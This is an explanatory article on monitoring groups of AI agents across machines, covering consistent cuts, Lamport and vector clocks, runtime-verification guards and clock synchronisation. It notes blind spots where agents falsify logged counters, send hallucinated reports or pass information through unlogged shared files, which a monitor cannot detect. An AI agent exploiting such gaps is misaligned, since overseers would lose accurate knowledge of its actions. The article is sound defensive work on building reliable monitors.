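# What can be known about the global state of AI agents running on many machines

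## What does it mean to know the state of many agents at once?

An AI agent is a running instance of an AI model, now usually a large language model, that acts through tools such as a code interpreter, a web browser or a payment service and exchanges messages with people and other agents. Developers often run agents in groups that split a task and work on it at the same time, in many cases on different machines. Whoever is responsible for a group will want to know things about it as a whole, such as how much of a shared budget remains, whether two agents are changing the same file, and whether all of them have stopped. These are questions about the group's *global state*, meaning the state of every agent together with the messages still in transit between them.

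Each machine holds only part of the global state, so anyone who wants the whole has to assemble it from reports that take time to arrive and may describe different moments. Researchers in distributed systems have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They found that, in general, no observer can learn what every part of a system was doing at one instant. But an observer can often learn a combination of states that could have occurred given everything on record, which is less informative but still useful.

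The theory was developed for ordinary computers, so applying it to language-model agents needs justification. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) identify four properties that agent teams share with distributed systems: each agent works from its own local context, agents communicate by messages, they act at the same time, and any of them may fail. They also tested teams of one to five agents on coding tasks. Teams that divided up the work themselves had problems familiar from distributed computing, including conflicting edits, communication overhead and waiting for slow members. The teams were small, and the experiments measured how well they worked, not how well they could be observed. The case for applying the theory of observation to agents therefore rests mostly on the four shared properties.

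### Agents, channels and local state

The theory describes each participant as a *process*, which performs one step after another. Here, each agent is one process. An *event* is one recorded step of one agent, which can be a local action, sending a message or receiving one. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) leaves the size of an event open, so an event could be a whole subprogram or a single machine instruction. For a language-model agent, the natural choices are one completed model call, one tool call or one message.

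A *machine* is a computer with its own clock, memory and disk. Several agents may run on one machine. They are separate processes, but they all stop if the machine fails.

A *channel* is any path by which information passes from one agent to another, such as direct messages or a shared file. Writing to the file counts as sending, and reading it counts as receiving. The *monitor* is the person or program that draws conclusions about the agents from messages and logs. It may be inside or outside the group, but either way it depends on the same slow and fallible delivery as the agents. An *unrecorded channel* is one whose traffic the monitor's logs do not capture.

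*Local state* is what one agent has at a given point in its history. For a language-model agent, this includes its context (instructions, earlier messages and tool results), the tool calls still awaiting results, and the sub-agents it has started. *Reliability-aware AI Agent Execution in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026), which deals with moving and restarting agents across machines, describes checkpoints with similar contents: reasoning context, workflow status, tool results, files and version information. The checkpoints omit the model's weights where each machine already has a copy.

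*Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's local state as what only that agent can directly change, which includes its context and its reasoning. A shared repository and the agent's mailbox belong to the environment because other agents can write to them. A message therefore counts as received only when it enters the agent's context, since it can't affect what the agent does while it sits unread in the mailbox.

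An agent's local state may not show what the agent has already done to the outside world. If an agent orders a payment and its machine fails before the confirmation arrives, the local state shows a pending call, but inspecting the agent can't reveal whether the bank moved the money. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a study of agents that return to an earlier checkpoint, treats the "outside world" as separate from the agent system because restoring an agent does not directly restore anything outside that system. A monitor therefore needs a separate record of these outside effects and has to reconcile it with the agents' own records.

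Nobody can read all the local states at one moment. Chandy and Lamport explain why in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985). A process can record its own state and the messages it sends and receives, but "it can record nothing else". To learn another process's state, it must send a request, and that state may have changed by the time the reply arrives. Without a common clock, the processes cannot coordinate to record their states at the same instant. The same limits apply to the monitor.

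Polling agents more often can make a monitor's picture of them more current and more complete, but it does not guarantee that the parts of that picture are consistent with each other, as Babaoğlu and Marzullo explain in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems*. Two monitors watching the same group of agents may form different pictures, each internally consistent, and reach opposite conclusions about the group.

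### Assumptions about delay and failure

How much a monitor can infer from silence or from a late message depends on what it may assume about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), distinguish three cases:

- In a *synchronous* system there are known upper limits on how long a message takes and on how much faster one process can run than another.
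- In an *asynchronous* system there are no such limits.
- In a *partially synchronous* system limits exist but nobody knows them in advance, or the limits are known but hold only from some unknown moment onward.

Groups of agents are rarely synchronous systems. The hardware may well have fixed limits on delay, but Babaoğlu and Marzullo observe that the layers of software above it can make the whole system behave asynchronously, and agents add more layers. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, the engineer Meiklejohn (2026) describes building an application with several coding agents and lists API timeouts, rate limits and long tasks among the things that cut agents off from one another. The cautious course is to assume an asynchronous system unless the operator can justify a limit on delay, because a method that works without such limits also works with them.

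Three kinds of failure matter. An agent that *crashes* behaves correctly until it stops. In *message loss*, a message never arrives because of a fault in the sender, the receiver or the network. A *Byzantine* agent may do anything, including sending false reports or conflicting reports to different recipients.

Byzantine failure, the last category, does not require intent. Meiklejohn counts a hallucinated bug fix as a Byzantine fault because the agent produces wrong output while appearing to work normally, and concludes that every agent is a potential Byzantine participant each time it responds. That is a reasonable warning to anyone who relies on an agent's description of its own work, but it is too broad when applied to the records. The program that runs an agent often logs messages and tool calls independently of what the model writes, so a hallucination in the text does not corrupt that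 log. In what follows, agents may make mistakes in their tasks, but their logged sends and receipts are assumed to be true except where the discussion concerns Byzantine failure.

### A budget of 100 credits

Three agents share a budget of 100 credits. A holds 50, B holds 30 and C holds 20. A sends 20 credits to B. A's balance falls to 30 when it sends the credits, and B's rises to 50 when it receives them. No credits enter or leave the group. To check that the total is still 100, a monitor asks each agent for its balance and adds up the replies.

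Suppose its question reaches A just after A sends the credits and reaches B just before B receives them. The replies are 30, 30 and 20, which add up to 80, so 20 credits seem to be missing.

Now suppose the question reaches A before A sends the transfer, so A replies 50. The whole transfer then takes place before the question reaches B, which also replies 50. With C's 20, the total is 120, even though all three agents answered truthfully and no message was lost.

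Both totals are wrong, but they are wrong in different ways, and to say how takes an account of order that does not depend on clocks. Lamport supplied one with the relation *happened-before*, written a → b. It is the smallest relation that satisfies three rules:

1. If a and b are events of the same agent and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message, then a → b.
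3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

In the example, A's send happened before B's receipt. If B then asks C to start a web search, A's send also happened before the search, even though A and C never communicated directly. Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other, meaning that no recorded chain of steps and messages leads from either one to the other. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous. If C had started the search on its own, the search would be concurrent with A's send even if they were an hour apart. Logs can preserve this ordering exactly with *vector clocks*, which are lists of counters sent along with the messages.

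Babaoğlu and Marzullo stress that a → b means only that a may have affected b. For example, the credits from A may have had nothing to do with B's request for a search. But the relation can rule out influence. If two events are concurrent, neither can have affected the other through the recorded channels.

A *cut* contains every event up to one chosen point in each agent's history. The monitor's poll makes a cut because each question reaches its agent at some point in that agent's history. The cut is *consistent* if, for every event in it, all the events that happened before that event are also in it. A cut already contains each agent's own earlier events, so it is consistent unless it contains the receipt of a message but not its sending.

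A has one event here, the send, and B has one, the receipt. That gives four possible cuts.

| Question reaches A | Question reaches B | Sum of balances | Credits in transit | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the send | before the receipt | 50 + 30 + 20 = 100 | 0 | yes |
| after the send | before the receipt | 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 | 20 | yes |
| after the send | after the receipt | 30 + 50 + 20 = 100 | 0 | yes |
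| before the send | after the receipt | 50 + 50 + 20 = 120 | none that could explain it | no |

The cut that gives 80 is consistent. It shows the credits as sent by A but not yet received by B, which was true while the message was in transit. The balances are correct, but their sum leaves out the 20 credits in the channel, which bring the total to 100. Better clocks would not have prevented the error. In *Global States*, a set of university lecture slides, Blanton (2026) imagines a perfect global clock by which every process saves its state at the same instant, and points out that this still leaves the messages to account for. If A's credits are in the network at noon, the three balances add up to 80 even if all of them are read at exactly noon.

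The cut that gives 120 is inconsistent because it includes B's receipt of a message but not A's sending of it. A and B never held 50 credits each at the same moment in any ordering of the events that puts the sending of each message before its receipt. Chandy and Lamport make the same point with two processes that pass a single token back and forth, where badly timed recording can show two tokens or none.

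A monitor that collects only balances cannot diagnose either error. A total of 80 could mean that credits are in transit or that someone has stolen them, and a total of 120 could just as well mean that an agent has forged some. If the replies also list the messages that each agent has sent and received, the monitor can check. In the first case, A's list shows a send with no matching receipt in B's list, so 20 credits are in transit. In the second, B's list shows a receipt with no matching send in A's list, so the monitor has to discard the cut or ask A again.

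Even when the total is 100, the agents may never have held the reported balances at the same time. Suppose C also sends its 20 credits to B, and they arrive before A's. If a monitor checks A after its send, C before its send, and B between the two receipts, it gets balances of 30, 20 and 50. These add up to 100, but they count C's 20 credits twice and leave out the 20 that A sent.

Wrong cuts can also lead a monitor to report a problem that does not exist. Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe three servers that send requests to one another, and a monitor that polls each server for the requests it has not yet answered. If the servers are polled at unlucky moments, their combined replies show each one waiting for another in a circle, and the monitor reports a deadlock that never occurred. An operator who restarted agents because of such a report would interrupt healthy work.

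A consistent cut is a state that could have occurred, given the order that the messages impose, but it may not have occurred in the actual run. Suppose that C starts its own search while A makes the transfer. One consistent cut includes the search but not the send, and another includes the send but not the search. Only one of these two states can have occurred, and the logs may not show which. Obtaining a consistent cut from a group that keeps working requires a snapshot algorithm.

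### Where language-model agents differ from ordinary services

The first difference is the length of a step. The theory treats an event as a single indivisible change. Yang and colleagues note that a model may reason for seconds or minutes while a tool call finishes in milliseconds, so other agents can change the shared environment several times while the model reasons. In one of their examples, A broadcasts a plan, B sends a correction, and C starts on the original plan before receiving the correction. It is therefore safer to record a long step as at least two events, reading the input and acting on it. If a log contains only the action and its finish time, a reader can't tell how old the information behind the action was.

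A message that reaches an agent during a model call usually waits until the call ends, so the effective delay is about as long as a step, and as variable, however fast the network is. This wait makes the system distributed in Lamport's sense, which requires that the time a message takes is not negligible compared with the time between events in one process. If only network time counted, agents that think for a minute and exchange messages in milliseconds would hardly qualify.

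Agents' behaviour is not repeatable either. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent's output for a given input is a sample from a probability distribution. Cuts and happened-before still apply, since Chandy and Lamport's model already allows several possible next events from the same state. Blanton remarks that a deterministic program, restarted from a consistent state, should reach the same result as the original run. Because agents are not deterministic in this way, an investigator who lacks part of an agent's log cannot count on filling the gap by running the agent again. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* adds that messages in natural language can drift in meaning from one exchange to the next without any visible error. A log can therefore prove that B received A's instruction without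 showing how B interpreted it.

A monitor also needs to know which agents are in the group. Chandy and Lamport assume a finite set of processes and channels. Lamport wrote that it would be trivial to let a process split into subprocesses, but did not pursue it. The mathematics is easy because starting a sub-agent counts as a message, so the start happened before everything the sub-agent does. In practice, though, new sub-agents are a problem for a monitor. If A starts a new agent D and gives it 10 credits, a poll of A, B and C will be 10 short while D holds them, and the monitor can't tell why from the replies of B and C. It can learn of D from A's local state, so that state has to include the sub-agents A has started. If A's machine fails before it reports, D may keep working without being on anyone's list.

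The hardest difference to manage is that agents can communicate along channels nobody planned. Meiklejohn had two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each create a database migration numbered 267 in separate working copies. The second silently overwrote the first through a directory of files, although neither agent had sent the other a message. The common frameworks give little protection against this. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reviews several of them, including AutoGen and MetaGPT, and finds that none makes explicit guarantees about the consistency of shared state.

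Lamport described the general problem in 1978. A person enters a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on another computer. The system may well order the second request before the first, because the phone call happened outside the system. No method that relies only on events inside the system can guarantee the right order.

The same gap can defeat the test for a consistent cut. Suppose A transfers its 20 credits to B by writing a note in a shared file that the monitor does not log. A lowers its own balance, and B reads the note and raises its balance. The logs show two local actions and no message. If the monitor reads A's balance before the change and B's after it, the total is again wrongly 120, but the cut passes the test because the logs contain no receipt without a matching send.

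## Which agent acted first, and could one have influenced another?

To use happened-before, a monitor has to infer it from logs. It can sort the entries by time of day, but the reliability of that order depends on how closely the machines' clocks agree. In two other methods, which need no clocks, each agent counts events and attaches its counts to the messages it sends.

In an example run with eight events, agent A reads its task, sends 20 credits to B, and then edits a shared configuration file. B receives the credits and sends C a request for a web search. C opens a document, receives B's request, and starts the search. An investigator later wants to know whether A's transfer or A's edit could have influenced the search.

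### Lamport's logical clocks

The logical clock that Lamport described in 1978 is a single counter, which each agent keeps for itself. It starts at zero, and the agent follows three rules:

1. Before each event, add one to the counter. The result is the event's number.
2. When sending a message, attach the number of the send.
3. When receiving a message, first raise the counter to the attached number if that is higher, then apply rule 1.

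A numbers its three events 1, 2 and 3. B's counter is at 0 when the credits arrive with the number 2 attached, so B raises the counter to 2 and gives the receipt the number 3. B's request to C gets the number 4. C gives the number 1 to opening its document, 5 to receiving the request and 6 to starting the search.

The numbers rise along each agent's history and across each message, so if one event happened before another, it has the smaller number. The investigator can use this to rule out some orderings. For example, C's search, numbered 6, cannot have happened before A's edit, numbered 3.

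A smaller number alone does not prove that one event happened before another, though. A's transfer (2) and A's edit (3) both have smaller numbers than C's search (6). The transfer happened before the search, by way of B, but the edit did not, because A sent no message after making it.

No other choice of numbers would help, as long as the investigator compares them by size. As Lamport explains, if a smaller number always meant an earlier event, concurrent events would need equal numbers. C's opening of the document is concurrent with both A's transfer and A's edit, so all three would need the same number. But the transfer happened before the edit, so it needs a smaller number.

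Lamport wanted the numbers so that agents could agree on a single sequence of events. If they sort all events by number and break ties by a fixed ranking of the agents, they all get the same list, which they can use to decide, for example, which agent gets a shared resource next. The list never puts an effect before its cause. But it puts A's edit before C's search only because of how the agents counted, so an investigator who takes the list for the actual history will see an order that the events do not support.

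### Vector clocks

Fidge and Mattern solved the problem in the late 1980s by having each agent keep a list of counters, one for every agent in the group. Before each event, an agent adds one to its own counter and stamps the event with the whole list. It attaches the list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger value of each counter, and then adds one to its own counter for the receipt.

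| Event | Lamport number | Vector (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| A reads its task | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| A sends credits to B | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| A edits the shared file | 3 | (3, 0, 0) |
| B receives the credits | 3 | (2, 1, 0) |
| B sends C a request | 4 | (2, 2, 0) |
| C opens a document | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| C receives the request | 5 | (2, 2, 2) |
| C starts the search | 6 | (2, 2, 3) |

One event happened before another exactly when none of its counters is higher than the other's and at least one is lower. A's transfer, (2, 0, 0), therefore happened before C's search, (2, 2, 3). A's edit, (3, 0, 0), did not happen before the search, because the edit's first counter is higher. The search did not happen before the edit either, because the search's second and third counters are higher, so the two events are concurrent.

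The stamp (2, 2, 3) on C's search shows that the search was C's third event and has the first two events of both A and B in its past. The edit was A's third event, so it is not in the search's past.

If every log survives and every receipt names the message received, a monitor can work out all the vectors afterwards, without agents carrying these lists. The lists become valuable when logs are missing. If B's machine fails and its log is lost, the stamp on C's events is the only thing in A's and C's logs that connects the transfer to the search, and it still proves that the transfer came first. Agents also need the lists to judge the order of events during the run.

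### The cost of exact order

With thousands of agents, the lists become long. Charron-Bost proved in *Concerning the size of clocks* (1990) that shorter lists would not work in general. For a group of *n* agents, *n* counters are enough to tell which events are ordered and which are concurrent, but fewer are not enough if we know only the number of agents.

An example shows why. The agents are arranged in a circle, and each takes a first step. Before receiving any messages, each agent tells every other agent except its right-hand neighbour about that step. It then waits for all the messages addressed to it and takes a final step. Each agent's final step could therefore have been influenced by every first step except its left-hand neighbour's.

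Suppose the stamps have fewer counters than there are agents. Each agent missed another agent's first step, and some counter must be higher at that step than at the agent's own final step, since otherwise the comparison test would wrongly put the missed step in its past. There are more agents than counters, so this must be the same counter for at least two agents, A and B. Let X and Y be that counter's values at the final steps of A and B, and x and y its values at the first steps that A and B missed, so x > X and y > Y. A did hear of the first step that B missed, so X ≥ y, and likewise Y ≥ x. Then x > X ≥ y > Y ≥ x, which is impossible.

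A different encoding does not get around the bound. Charron-Bost considers giving each agent its own prime number, raising each prime to the power of that agent's counter, and multiplying the results. With 2, 3 and 5 for A, B and C, the transfer becomes 2² = 4, the edit 2³ = 8, and the search 2² × 3² × 5³ = 4,500. Stamps are then compared by divisibility instead of as lists, and 4 divides 4,500 but 8 does not. Each stamp is a single number, but it still contains three independent counts. The bound applies to the number of counts and does not set a minimum size in bytes. *Causality Is Expensive (and What To Do About It)* quotes Schwarz and Mattern as saying that a definite theorem about size would have to state the minimum amount of information a stamp must contain.

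For 1,200 agents, a list of four-byte counters takes 4,800 bytes, about as much as 800 words of English. A million events stamped with this list would add 4.8 GB to the logs. *Analysis of Bounds on Hybrid Vector Clocks* (2015) calls a list of size *n* prohibitive and proposes a hybrid with physical clocks to shorten it. This may be right for a database that handles many tiny operations, but it's less convincing for language-model agents, whose messages are often several kilobytes long and follow model calls that take seconds.

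A harder problem is that *n* counts every agent that has ever taken part. Each short-lived sub-agent adds a counter, and nobody can safely drop it while its events still matter. But many groups are more restricted than the general case. If all messages pass through one coordinator, the circle of missed steps can't arise, because whatever the coordinator has received lies in the past of everything it later sends. Smaller stamps may then be exact. Kulkarni and Vaidya's *Effectiveness of Delaying Timestamp Computation* lists many alternatives, including designs that give up exactness for a fixed size.

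### News of a remote event needs a chain of messages

Vector clocks record which events could have influenced an agent. Chandy and Misra, in *How Processes Learn* (1986), defined what an agent can know about the others. An agent *knows* a fact if the fact is true in every possible run of the system in which that agent has had exactly the same events. Once C has received B's request, C knows that B sent it, because there is no run in which C receives the request without B having sent it. C does not know whether A has edited the file, because C's events could be the same either way.

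Under this definition, an agent knows everything it could conclude from its history, and a lucky guess is not knowledge. A language model may miss some of these conclusions or assert things that don't follow from its context. The results below therefore describe the most that any agent could know, however capable its model.

Their main theorem on learning says that if B does not know a fact, and C later knows that B knows it, then a chain of messages must have led from B to C in between. An agent must receive a message to learn a fact that depends only on what other agents do. An agent that reasons for ten minutes without input therefore learns nothing about what the others have done in that time.

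An agent can learn a fact from a message that does not mention it. Chandy and Misra describe five processes in a row, p, q, r, s and t, which pass a single token back and forth between neighbours. When r holds the token, r knows that q knows that p does not hold it. No process has to report on p, because the system's rules only let the token get back to p through q. Agents that improvise therefore have to report more than agents that follow a strict protocol, which can learn a good deal from few messages.

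A true report may be out of date when it arrives. Chandy and Misra prove that no process can exactly track a changing condition of another, because it must be unsure of the condition at the moment the condition changes. A monitor's view of a remote agent therefore generally shows that agent's past state, and faster messages shorten the delay without removing it.

A monitor can know a remote agent's present state only by keeping the agent from changing it without permission. This follows from the companion theorem on how knowledge is lost. If the monitor knows that A is paused, A can't resume until a chain of messages has led from the monitor to A. Otherwise the monitor would still "know" that A was paused after it had resumed, and by definition nothing false can be known. In practice, A has to promise not to resume until the monitor allows it, and the software that runs A has to enforce the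 promise. Locks work this way. Because A can't act freely while the monitor is certain of its state, operators can't use this method for everything at once.

Chandy and Misra also show that agents in such a system can never gain or lose *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If two agents confirm a plan by message, the one that sends the last confirmation can't be sure it arrived. If the other agent replies to confirm that it did, that agent can't be sure its reply arrived.

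### A merge while the failure report is in transit

These limits affect agents while they work, as well as investigators afterward. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) builds them into the conditions under which an agent may act. The logic extends ZipperGen, a framework that derives a separate program for each agent from one workflow that a programmer writes for the whole group. Every branch in the workflow is owned by one agent. Before choosing a branch, the owner evaluates a condition, called a *guard*, using only events that happened before its decision.

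Bollig's main example is a code review with four agents. An Orchestrator distributes a patch to a TestRunner and a Security agent, which work in parallel, and sends a merge proposal to a Committer. The reviewers may revise their findings after the first report. The Committer may merge only if both of these conditions hold in the part of the history visible to it:

- The TestRunner's latest visible state concerns the version proposed for merging, and its tests have passed with no later failure.
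- The Security agent's latest visible state concerns the same version, and its scan has cleared the patch with no later critical finding.

The guard expresses "with no later failure" with a *since* operator. The condition is true at an event of the TestRunner if its status was once "passed" and has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since. The status returns to "pending" whenever the TestRunner takes up a new version, so a pass for an old version cannot count for the new one. If the Committer has heard nothing from a reviewer, the condition on that reviewer is false and the merge does not go ahead.

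In the run that Bollig discusses, the TestRunner reports a pass, and the report reaches the Committer before the merge proposal does. The TestRunner then runs another check, finds a failure and sends an update. While the update is in transit, the Committer evaluates its guard. The latest state it can see is the pass, so the guard is true and it merges.

A log sorted by send time would show the pass, then the failure, then the merge. A monitor using that log would have blocked the merge, and an investigator might later conclude that the Committer had ignored a failed test. Vector clocks would show that the Committer's decision was concurrent with the TestRunner sending the failure report, so the Committer could not have known of the failure through any recorded channel. The sorted log may well be right about which came first in time, but that order doesn't establish what the Committer knew.

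The merge still put a faulty patch in the code. Bollig's guard makes the decision correct given the information that had arrived, but it allows merging until a failure becomes visible. To prevent the bad merge, a team would have to use the exception in Chandy and Misra's result and have the TestRunner wait for the Committer's decision before running further checks, or have the Committer wait until the TestRunner declares that it has finished.

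#### How the guard gets its information

The Committer does not collect the TestRunner's full history. Each agent evaluates the parts of every guard on its own events and passes on the results. To do this, it keeps a vector clock and two tables. One table holds the truth value of each part of each guard at the latest visible event of every agent. The other holds the variables that guards compare across agents, such as the version under review. At each event, the agent's monitor does the following:

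1. If the event is a receipt, it compares the clock in the message with its own. Wherever the message is ahead on some agent, it copies that agent's rows from the message, and then it keeps the larger value of each counter.
2. It saves the truth values from its own previous event.
3. It adds one to its own counter and updates its local variables.
4. It evaluates every part of every guard at the new event and records the results.
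5. If the event is a send, it attaches the clock and both tables to the message.

A short record is enough because one saved truth value replaces the whole history. The condition "no failure since the last pass" is true now if the status is "passed" now, or if the condition was true at the previous event and the status is still neither "failed" nor "pending". In the example, the condition becomes true when the tests pass, stays true through a "checking" event and becomes false at the failure.

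The clock comparison in step 1 handles messages that arrive out of order. Suppose the failure report arrives before the earlier pass report. A Committer that acted on whichever report arrived last would merge. With the clocks, the monitor finds that the pass report is not ahead of what it already has on the TestRunner, so it leaves the failure in the table. The same comparison works for information relayed by other agents.

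Bollig proves that an agent's monitor always computes the correct value for the guard at an event, meaning the value that the logic assigns given that event's causal past. This holds for any run and any order of processing that respects happened-before. He also checked the central definitions and the theorem in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but not the bounds on the tables' size. The theorem assumes that each message delivers the clock and tables as the sender's monitor produced them, so it does not cover agents that falsify their counters. It also can't show that the status "passed" reflects a worthwhile test.

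#### Measured costs

Bollig measured the monitor's own processing time on a laptop-class Intel processor. The ranges below cover local events, sends and receipts. The last three rows use artificial guards made of many comparisons.

| Guard | Agents | Time per event (ms) | Monitor data per message (KB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 4 | 0.047–0.072 | 1.2 |
| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 2 | 0.135–0.158 | 1.1 |
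| 16 comparisons, 4 variables | 32 | 0.209–0.557 | 17.0 |
| 128 comparisons, 128 variables | 8 | 1.976–2.979 | 58.0 |

The measured times exclude encoding and transmitting the messages, storing the runtime's state and processing the messages' content, and no language model ran during the measurements. Still, a fraction of a millisecond is short compared with a model call. The amount of data attached to each message matters more, and it grew by about half a kilobyte per agent between 2 and 32 agents. If that growth stayed linear, as the design implies, 1,200 agents with the same 16 comparisons would attach roughly 640 KB to every message, over a hundred times the size of the vector clock alone.

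A guard rarely needs entries for every agent. Bollig points out that the earlier logic on which his is based keeps entries only for agents that some guard names, and that the same can be done here. A Committer in a group of 1,200 agents would then carry rows only for the TestRunner and the Security agent. This is consistent with Charron-Bost's bound, which applies to ordering every pair of events, because finding the latest visible state of two named agents is an easier task.

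Bollig also tested whether a coding agent could write such guards, running OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-6 Astra three times on each of two small tasks. All six workflows eventually worked. In one run, Codex first put the *since* operator in the wrong place, so the guard checked the deciding agent's own history instead of the remote agent's. The misplaced operator still gave a valid formula, so checking validity alone would not have revealed the mistake, but Codex found it through tests it had written itself. Six runs are too few to estimate how often this happens.

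### When agents communicate outside the log

Vector clocks miss influence that passes through unrecorded channels, which can also make the test for a consistent cut unreliable. In the example with eight events, A's edit of the shared file has the stamp (3, 0, 0) and C's search has the stamp (2, 2, 3), so the comparison test classifies them as concurrent. But suppose C read the file just before it searched and used A's edit to decide what to look for. The edit then influenced the search directly, even though the vectors indicate no influence.

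Systems that deliver messages in causal order can miss causal links formed outside the message system. This is one of the main objections to them in *Understanding the Limitations of Causally and Totally Ordered Communication* (Cheriton and Skeen, 1993). In the paper's factory example, two copies of a control program share a database. One copy handles a request to start processing a batch of goods, and the other handles a request to stop it shortly afterwards. Each updates the database and then announces the result. Because the database is not part of the message system, the system treats the two announcements as unrelated, and a recipient may get "stop" before "start" and wrongly treat the batch as still running.

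The hidden channel can also be something outside the computers. In another of their examples, a furnace controller reports a fire, a separate program reports that the fire is out, and the controller reports a second fire. A third process receives "fire out" last and wrongly concludes that the fire is out. The fire connected the reports. Language-model agents have many such connections, including web pages, issue trackers, email accounts and the people they talk to.

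Cheriton and Skeen recommend a good remedy for shared stores. The store gives every record a version number, which goes up with each write, and each message about the record includes the number. Recipients can then put the messages in the right order, whatever order they arrive in. A monitor can do the equivalent by logging which version each agent wrote or read. If A's edit produced version 8 of the file and C read version 8, the monitor can treat the write as a send and the read as a receipt, which correctly makes the edit part of the search's past.

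Channels through people or the physical world usually have no version numbers. Lamport offered two ways to deal with this. In his telephone example, the caller can read out the timestamp of the first request, and the friend can ask for a later timestamp on the second. Or the system can use physical clocks that agree closely enough to put the two requests in the right order.

Cheriton and Skeen went further, concluding that version numbers and similar methods make causally ordered delivery unnecessary. They argued that the application should handle ordering because it knows what the data means, and cited the end-to-end principle, under which such functions belong at the endpoints of a network. Their article drew a published response, and *Cheriton and Skeen* (2013), a set of reading group notes from MIT CSAIL, remarks that people often misapply the principle. In the article, Cheriton and Skeen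 concede that external channels can in theory cause trouble for their own approach too, for instance when someone passes on an update before the database has committed it.

Much of that dispute does not affect a monitor. Several of Cheriton and Skeen's complaints are about the overhead of delaying messages until earlier ones have arrived, and a monitor that only records order doesn't delay messages. The objection about hidden channels does apply, but only to a finding that two events were concurrent. That finding is provisional because someone may later discover a channel between the events that the logs missed. Such a discovery can add links to the known order of events but can't remove any, so if accurate logs prove that A's transfer happened before C's search, that finding will stand.

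### Possible influence and actual cause

Even proof that one agent acted before another shows only that the first could have influenced the second. Cheriton and Skeen use the term *false causality* for cases where a process sends one message after receiving another, but a timer or some outside input actually triggered the send.

False causality increases as agents communicate more. When agents message each other constantly, nearly every event from a few minutes ago could have influenced whatever any agent does next. A vector clock records these possible influences accurately, but it is little help to an investigator who wants to know which of ten thousand earlier events led an agent to delete a file.

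Conventional programs can narrow down what influenced a result by recording the inputs they used. In the financial trading systems that Cheriton and Skeen helped to design, each computed price includes the identifier and version of the price from which the program derived it. This records actual dependence, because the program's formula uses only that input. A language model has no such formula, so a record of its inputs can't show which of them made a difference. The software around an agent can still shorten the list of candidates considerably by logging exactly which messages and documents were in the context at each model call. The agent's own explanation of what influenced it would itself need checking.

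The content of the messages sometimes shows whether one agent influenced another. If C's search contains a long random identifier that appeared only in A's edit, C almost certainly got it from that edit, even if the logs show no connection. Otherwise, an investigator can restart C from its saved context with B's request removed and see whether it still searches. The same context can produce different outputs, so the investigator needs many runs with the request and many without it to estimate how much the request raised the probability of the search.

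## What does a wall-clock timestamp prove?

Vector clocks leave two events unordered if no recorded messages connect them. Time of day could order them, because every event happens at some time whether or not anyone sends a message. But a log contains only a reading of one machine's clock, which may have been wrong.

### How a machine sets its clock

A clock's *offset* is how far it differs from a reference clock at a given moment, and its *drift* is the rate at which the offset changes. *Network Time Protocol Version 4* (Mills, Martin and colleagues, 2010) specifies NTP, the protocol many computers use to set their clocks over a network. It typically allows for a drift of 15 parts per million, or about 1.3 seconds a day, so a machine has to keep checking its clock against a server.

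For each check, the machine sends a request and the server replies, which gives four readings:

- T1, the machine's clock when it sends the request
- T2, the server's clock when the request arrives
- T3, the server's clock when it sends the reply
- T4, the machine's clock when the reply arrives

The machine then estimates how far the server's clock is ahead of its own, and how long the messages spent travelling:

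offset = ½ [(T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)]

round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2)

Suppose agent A's machine is 10 ms behind the server. Its request takes 2 ms, the server takes 1 ms to answer, and the reply takes 8 ms. If A's clock reads 100 ms when it sends the request, the four readings are 100, 112, 113 and 111. The formula gives an offset of ½ (12 + 2) = 7 ms, so A's machine moves its clock forward by 7 ms and is still 3 ms behind.

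The formula is exact only if both messages take equally long. Otherwise it is wrong by half the difference between the two delays, here ½ (8 − 2) = 3 ms. The machine can't detect the error, because it would have recorded the same four readings if its clock had been 7 ms behind and each message had taken 5 ms. Stanton's (2026) tutorial on more precise protocols also lists equal delays as an assumption. Averaging many exchanges doesn't help if replies always travel more slowly than requests.

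The readings still limit the error. In the example, the two delays add up to 10 ms and neither can be negative, so the true offset lies between 2 and 12 ms. NTP therefore counts half the round-trip delay towards a clock's maximum error, and adds an allowance that grows with the time since the last check. This works even in an asynchronous system, where nobody knows in advance how long a round trip will take. Once it has taken 10 ms, the estimate can't be off by more than 5 ms, provided that the server's clock is right and drift during the exchange is negligible.

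### How closely clocks can agree

A better exchange of messages would not remove the error entirely. Lundelius (1984) proved in *Synchronizing Clocks in a Distributed System* that if the longest possible message delay exceeds the shortest by *u*, no algorithm can guarantee to synchronize *n* clocks more closely than *u*(1 − 1/*n*).

The proof assumes that clocks run at a perfect rate, nothing fails, every machine can message every other machine directly, and all delays stay within known bounds. Real systems are less favourable, so the limit holds for them too. The limit is on how closely an algorithm can guarantee the clocks will agree, and they may happen to end up closer in any particular run.

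The argument is easiest to follow with two machines, A and B, and delays between 1 and 3 ms, so *u* is 2 ms. In one run, every message from A to B takes 1 ms and every message from B to A takes 3 ms. In a second run, everything on A happens 2 ms earlier, but A's clock is also 2 ms further ahead, so it shows the same reading at each step. Messages from A now take 3 ms and messages to A take 1 ms, which is still within the limits. Both machines send and receive the same messages at the same clock readings in both runs, so any algorithm makes the same corrections. But because A's clock started 2 ms further ahead in the second run, corrections that made the clocks agree in the first would leave them 2 ms apart in the second. The best compromise is to leave them 1 ms apart in each run, which is *u*(1 − 1/2).

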